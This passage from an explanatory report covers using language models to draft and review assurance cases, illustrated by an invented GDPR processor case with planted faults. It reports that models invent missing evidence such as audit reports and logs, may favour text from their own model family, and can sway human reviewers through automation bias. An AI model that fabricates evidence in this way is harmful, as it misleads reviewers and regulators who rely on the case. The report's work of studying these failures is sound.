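| Uncertainty | Nobody knows how many controllers ask by telephone |

Several of these are failure conditions of the kind that Graydon and Lehman complain about, as are many examples in the taxonomy itself, such as a battery that comes loose in flight. Gohar and colleagues suggest that the categories could also help language models, but they did not test this. Graydon and Lehman propose giving the checklist to people and seeing whether a model still finds anything they miss.

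Defeaters are usually written in a short form ("unless the battery monitor is inaccurate") that gives later readers little information. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard form for recording them. They derived 16 criteria from 46 papers and arranged them under six questions: what, why, who, when, where and how. The card records the element under attack, the reason, the assumptions behind the doubt, who or what raised it, when it would arise, how the developers responded, and what risk remains.

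Filling in a card makes an empty objection obvious. Gohar and colleagues found that several published defeaters amounted to "Unless it doesn't work", which leaves most of the fields blank. A developer could filter a model's output the same way, by requiring every field and discarding defeaters without a definite trigger or reason. However, the model might invent the missing details, as it might with an empty evidence field.

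A complete card can also help readers spot a weak response, because the causes and the remedy are on the same page. One of the example cards describes a drone whose sensors sometimes disagree about nearby obstacles, with partly hidden objects and radar clutter among the causes. The proposed remedy is to keep the camera from pointing too near the sun, which deals with glare but does nothing about radar clutter.

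Gohar and colleagues have not yet tested the cards with users. They warn of "defeater hacking", in which an author records only harmless doubts to make a case look robust. Language models make this much easier. An author could leave out the mailbox and generate fifty minor defeaters for R18, each with a neat answer.

### When similar models write and review

When the same family of models both writes and reviews a case, the reviewer may share the writer's blind spots. If a model omits the receipt of requests because similar texts rarely mention it, another model with much the same training may not detect the omission. The implicit assumptions that GPT-3.5 failed to challenge are the faults that both are most likely to overlook.

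None of the studies of assurance cases measures how often different models make the same errors. Yu and colleagues found that four models from three companies gave different grades, but all four invented things, missed duplicate labels and overlooked undeveloped elements. A mixed panel would therefore help with some errors and not others. The results for legal inference are similar. Alshehri and colleagues' mixed panel made fewer errors than the best single model, but all its members confused "all" with "any" in the same question.

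A model reviewer might also favour text written by a model from its own family. The requirements study by Nair and Anish allows a rough check, because GPT-5 wrote the requirements and GPT-5.4, from the same company, graded them. GPT-5.4's average score for the correctness of the GDPR requirements (3.81) was close to the engineers' (3.74). These averages show no sign of large favouritism, though they may cover different samples and could hide many individual errors. In the PATROLIoT study, by contrast, the model judge rated two sets of explanations about equally when the expert clearly preferred one.

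Fluency may also sway a reviewer, since generated text is usually fluent whether or not it is correct. A developer could test for this with two versions of the R18 case, one describing an approved procedure and a real consultation in clumsy English, and the other describing only the draft procedure in polished prose. A reviewer that graded the second version higher would be judging the writing rather than the evidence. To test for favouritism at the same time, the developer could have models from two families rewrite each version without changing its content, and then compare the grades.

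The lack of documents is easier to fix. A program can attach to each evidence element the passage it cites and the file's date and status, and the prompt can instruct the model to answer "cannot judge" when the passage is missing. This should remove many of the objections about documents the model was not given. It would also let the model detect that the "approved procedure" is still a draft, which the case alone does not show.

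All these measures still require a person to sort the real faults from the false ones. Graydon and Lehman argue that supervising a model is a different task from reviewing a case, and that nobody knows how well people do it. An engineer who reads Gemini's report that both G3 goals lack support has to go back to the diagram to find that one of them is supported. With forty entries to get through, the engineer may accept the report without checking.

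## Human review and the order of checks

Programs should remove the simple faults before anyone reads the case, so that reviewers have less to check by hand. The order below runs roughly from the checks that take the least effort to those that take the most. It follows from what each method can and can't detect, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Check | Input | What counts as failure | What to do next |
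|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Schema and well-formedness | The generated file and the rules of the notation | An unreadable file, a forbidden link, a loop, or an unsupported claim not marked as undeveloped | Repair the format with a program; mark the claim as undeveloped |
| 2. Document links | The evidence elements and the firm's files | The file doesn't open, lacks the quoted passage or is out of date | Search again, then write "not found" |
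| 3. Repeat generation | About five cases from the same prompt and files | An element appears in only some runs, or in different places | Decide whether the argument needs it, and where |
| 4. Inference or logic | Each claim with the quoted passages or sub-claims beneath it | "Not entailment", or a counterexample | Move or replace the evidence; add the missing condition |
| 5. Search for defeaters | The repaired case with its quoted passages | A specific doubt that the files don't answer | Find evidence, change the practice or record the risk |
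| 6. Domain expert | The case, the documents and the open doubts | Evidence that is too weak, or that doesn't match what staff do | Collect better evidence or withdraw the claim |
| 7. Lawyer or assessor | The law and the whole case | A main claim that misstates the duty, or a case that doesn't establish it | Correct the claim and start again from the first check |

The main claim is an exception to this order. A lawyer should read it before the model drafts anything beneath it, because an error there wastes all the later work. The full legal review still comes last.

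Every repair should also send the case back to the first check, because a repair can introduce new faults.

### Five planted faults in the R18 case

This invented version of the R18 case contains five planted faults:

- **C0**, main claim: the processor answers the controller's written questions when the controller consults the supervisory authority before risky processing.
  - **A1**, argument: the processor has accepted the duty, has a working procedure and receives the controller's requests.
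    - **C1**, sub-claim: the contract contains the duty.
      - **E1**, evidence: the contract clause.
      - **E2**, evidence: the current procedure document, dated 2025.
    - **C2**, sub-claim: a working procedure exists.
      - **E3**, evidence: the record of a consultation in 2023.
      - **E4**, evidence: an internal audit report on the procedure.
    - **C3**, sub-claim: requests reach the staff who follow the procedure.

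C3 has no evidence, E2 belongs under C2, and the audit report E4 doesn't exist. The consultation record is genuine, but the processor rewrote its procedure two years later. C0 is narrower than the law, because Article 28(3)(f) requires the processor to assist the controller, and answering written questions is only one way to do so.

The table predicts which check should catch each fault. The predictions are reasoning from how the methods work, not the results of an experiment.

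| Fault | Check that should catch it | Why | How it could still slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3 has no evidence | Well-formedness | A program can count the elements under each claim | A model fills the gap with an invented mailbox log |
| E2 is under the wrong sub-claim | Inference | A procedure doesn't show what a contract contains | Both texts mention prior consultation, and the model relies on shared words |
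| E4 doesn't exist | Document links | No file opens | The link leads to a real audit report on something else |
| C0 narrows the duty | Lawyer | Someone has to compare it with the law | The lawyer reads only the case |
| E3 is out of date | Document links, then the domain expert | A program can compare the two dates, and the expert knows what changed | The file doesn't record when the current procedure took effect |

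Repeat generation could help with E2. If four other runs put the procedure document under C2, its position in this one looks like a mistake. Repeat generation would do little for C0 if the narrow wording came from the prompt. The narrow claim may even do better on the inference check, since evidence about answering questions supports it more easily than a claim about assistance in general.

A solver would miss the misplaced document unless someone had written a rule about which kinds of evidence can support a claim about a contract. The search for defeaters offers another chance to catch the problem with E3, if the prompt includes both dates.

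After the corrections, C2 rests on the procedure document alone, because E4 is gone and the expert has rejected E3. That document does little to show that the procedure works. The corrected C0 is also broader, so the argument now has to cover help other than answering questions. The expert and the lawyer therefore need to review the repaired case as a whole, not just confirm that someone has dealt with each entry on a list.

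### What only people can settle

A model can compare C0 with the wording of Article 28, and a good one might flag that "answers written questions" is narrower than "assists". But how much help a small payroll company must give under the article's limits is a legal judgement, and a model's output doesn't bind a regulator or a court. An engineer's approval isn't enough either. Ikhwantri and colleagues note that the domain experts in their wildfire monitor study were not legal authorities on the Cyber Resilience Act, and that their system cannot guarantee success in a legal audit.

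Whether the evidence is enough depends partly on facts outside the files. A domain expert can ask staff to show how they would handle a request, and may learn that they stopped using the procedure months ago. Whether the evidence is enough also depends on how much doubt the firm should accept. One successful consultation might be enough for a processor that handles staff rotas, but not for one that handles medical records. Someone with authority has to decide how much doubt is acceptable before a model can apply that threshold.

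A manufacturer that declares its own product compliant remains responsible for that declaration even if a language model drafted the assurance case. No outside authority has to accept a self-assessed case, so the manufacturer would benefit from a reviewer who had no part in generating it. The file should name whoever approved each part and record which documents they opened and which doubts they accepted.

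### Over-reliance on the draft

The R18 case passes several checks before it reaches the lawyer, but none of them tests whether C0 matches the law. Seeing those passes could still make the lawyer less careful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two resulting kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem the tool didn't flag. In the R18 case, accepting a model's statement that E3 is current would be an error of commission, while overlooking the narrow main claim because no program had flagged it would be an error of omission.

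The strength of automation bias is uncertain, especially among professionals. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, although its breakdown of the nine adds up to ten. Many of the positive results came from online workers who had no stake in the task. Of the seven studies in which experts did realistic work, three found much weaker evidence of bias and four found none. Lawyers and engineers may therefore be less swayed by a bad draft than the early experiments suggest, but none of these studies concerned assurance cases.

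Reviewers can reduce over-reliance by forming a view before they see the draft, one of the measures listed in *Trusting the Tool*. For R18, the lawyer would write down what Articles 28 and 36 require before reading C0, and the engineer would list what has to go right between a request and an answer before reading A1. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone. An exact quotation with a clause number probably meets that condition better than a set of highlighted words.

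Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, models how much the order of work might matter in safety analysis. Let h be the probability that a person working alone finds a given problem, and m the probability that the model finds it. If the model drafts first and one person reviews the draft, the expected share of problems found is

Q = m + (1 − m) × a × t × h

Here a is the share of the reviewer's ability that remains after reading the draft, and t is the effect of a shorter schedule. Siddique obtains a = 0.168 by multiplying three effects of the draft: it narrows what the reviewer considers (0.8), leaves only part of the reviewer's effort for independent searching (0.3), and makes the reviewer drop some findings that the model did not produce (0.7). With h = 0.85, m = 0.65 and t = 0.6, Q is 0.68, which is lower than for the person working alone.

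If the person works first and the model then looks for gaps, the formula becomes

Q = h + (1 − h) × b × m

where b allows for suggestions that the person rejects and for the influence of the person's analysis on the model. With b = 0.49, Q is 0.90.

Siddique chose these numbers as illustrations and did not measure them. The second formula also leaves out time pressure, although Siddique says it applies to the person's first analysis. If a tighter schedule reduced h by 15%, the result would be 0.81, again worse than an unaided person with enough time. Siddique also makes an arithmetic error, giving 0.74 as the value of m at which drafting first does no harm, when the formula gives 0.84. The model is still useful for showing that a manager who cuts review time because the draft arrived quickly could lose whatever the draft contributed.

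Siddique considers two other arrangements. People and the model can work separately and combine their results, or the model can do only supporting work such as formatting and cross-referencing. Separate work scores 0.88 with three people, but the formula still gives 0.88 without the model, so nearly all of the score comes from having three people.

An assessor can't tell from a finished case how people and the model divided the work. Siddique suggests asking about this for each part of the work, and asking whether the claims came from the model with only light editing. If the model drafted first, the assessor should also ask for evidence that it performs well enough on comparable tasks.

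### Designing a rating exercise

A firm can run a blind comparison to find out whether its generated cases are as good as those its engineers write. For each of, say, 20 requirements, an engineer and the model would each write a case from the same documents. An editor would put all the cases into one template and remove obvious differences of style. After scoring the cases, the raters would guess whether an engineer or the model wrote each one. If they are right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed.

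The raters should work independently, and none of them should have helped write the cases or build the generator. They should answer a separate question about each property, because a single overall score would let a tidy structure offset an invented document.

| Property | Question | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Internal consistency | Do any two statements contradict each other? | Domain expert |
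| Structural coherence | Does each element help to support the one above it? | Domain expert |
| Grounding | Does the cited file exist and contain the passage? | Anyone with access to the files |
| Sufficiency | Is the evidence strong enough for the claim as worded? | Domain expert |
| Legal adequacy | If the main claim is true, has the firm met its duty? | Lawyer |

A program can check well-formedness, and repeatability requires several cases for the same requirement.

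Someone other than the raters should then plant known faults, like the five above, in a random selection of both kinds of case. The share of planted faults that a rater finds shows how far to trust that rater when they report no faults in the other cases. The raters shouldn't know how many faults were planted.

The firm can then calculate Cohen's kappa for each pair of raters. Suppose that two experts judge whether the evidence is sufficient for each of 40 claims:

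| | Second expert: sufficient | Second expert: not sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| First expert: sufficient | 22 | 6 |
| First expert: not sufficient | 4 | 8 |

They agree on 30 of the 40 claims, so the observed agreement p_o is 0.75. The first expert answers "sufficient" 70% of the time and the second 65% of the time. If their answers were unrelated, they would both say "sufficient" for 0.70 × 0.65 = 0.455 of the claims and both say "not sufficient" for 0.30 × 0.35 = 0.105. The agreement expected by chance, p_e, is therefore 0.56, and

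κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.75 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.43

The experts agree more often than chance would explain, but they still differ on a quarter of the claims. The firm should calculate kappa before the experts discuss their answers, then use the discussion to find out whether they disagreed about the facts or about the standard of proof.

Planted faults also make kappa more informative, because the experts are less likely to give nearly every claim the same answer. The faults provide known answers against which to check the experts' judgments, which matters because two experts can agree and both be wrong.

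The same data can give a rough estimate of the faults that nobody found. Bloomfield tried this with lists of defeaters from ChatGPT and Gemini, using a method that biologists use to count fish. If one rater finds n₁ real faults, another finds n₂, and m of them are the same, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

If one rater finds six faults, the other finds five, and three appear in both lists, the estimated total, N, is 10. The raters have found eight different faults between them, so about two remain. Applying the method to Bloomfield's lists suggested a total of about 70 defeaters, of which the models had found about 40, but he called the figure speculative and not meaningful. The method assumes that the searches are independent. Two models with similar training tend to find the same things, as would two engineers from the same department, and this makes the estimate too low.

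The exercise can also measure over-reliance. Each rater would judge a link, see a tool's verdict, and then judge the link again. Some of the verdicts would be deliberately wrong. The relevant measure is how often wrong advice overturns a judgement that was correct at first, as described in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias in pathology.

### Risks, time and regulators

The same model can be fairly safe in one task and dangerous in another. According to Yu and colleagues, a 2025 review by Simon Diemert and colleagues identified four common uses of language models in assurance, proposed seven more, and gave a method for weighing each one's risks and benefits. Viger and colleagues, including Diemert, describe a "bow-tie" framework for this purpose. A bow-tie diagram puts an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, with barriers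 on both sides.

For R18, the unwanted event might be an invented audit report entering the case. One cause is a template that requires evidence for every claim, and allowing an empty field is a barrier against it. A possible consequence is that the processor assures its customers of something it can't prove, and the link check is the barrier against that. The diagram would show the firm which risks have only one barrier or none.

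Updates show why each use of a model needs its own analysis. In *Supporting Change Impact Assessment with LLMs*, Viger, Murphy and colleagues propose asking a model which parts of a case a change affects. If the processor rewrites its procedure, the model should list both the procedure document and the old consultation record. An irrelevant suggestion takes a few minutes to dismiss, but if the model leaves out the record, reviewers may never look at it again. In early tests, models did well on tightly limited changes, such as replacing one argument pattern with another throughout a case.

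Training and validation are further safeguards, and Zafar, Carella and Mata (2025) recommend both in *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes*, which analyses the risks in how engineers work with these models. They add that more research is needed to establish whether the remedies work.

The main benefit that firms expect is a saving of time, which has to include the work that the model creates:

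net time saved = time to write and review by hand − time to set up, check, repair and review the generated case

None of the studies discussed here measured whether using LLMs saves work once human checking is counted. The Trusta experiment comes closest, but its participants had no real documents to check. Graydon and Lehman found that 6 of the 14 works they surveyed gave cost as a motive, yet none of the three kinds of evaluation they describe involves timing the work. Siddique reports that some vendors and consultants claim reductions of 60–80% in certification effort, and slides from NASA list a reduction in manual work on software documentation only as a potential impact. Checking could cancel out much of the saving. In one study that Siddique cites, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote for a hazard analysis.

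Regulators' positions are also unclear. Graydon and Lehman quote a US Federal Aviation Administration roadmap, which says that software can automatically generate the documents that support certification, but this doesn't mean the agency will accept them. Bloomfield, drawing on a principle of UK nuclear regulation, treats a safety case as a way for a firm to show that it understands its system. A regulator who takes this view would have good reason to question the firm's staff about the case as well as read it. Questioning could reveal, for example, that nobody at the processor can explain why C3 matters, which the document alone would not show.
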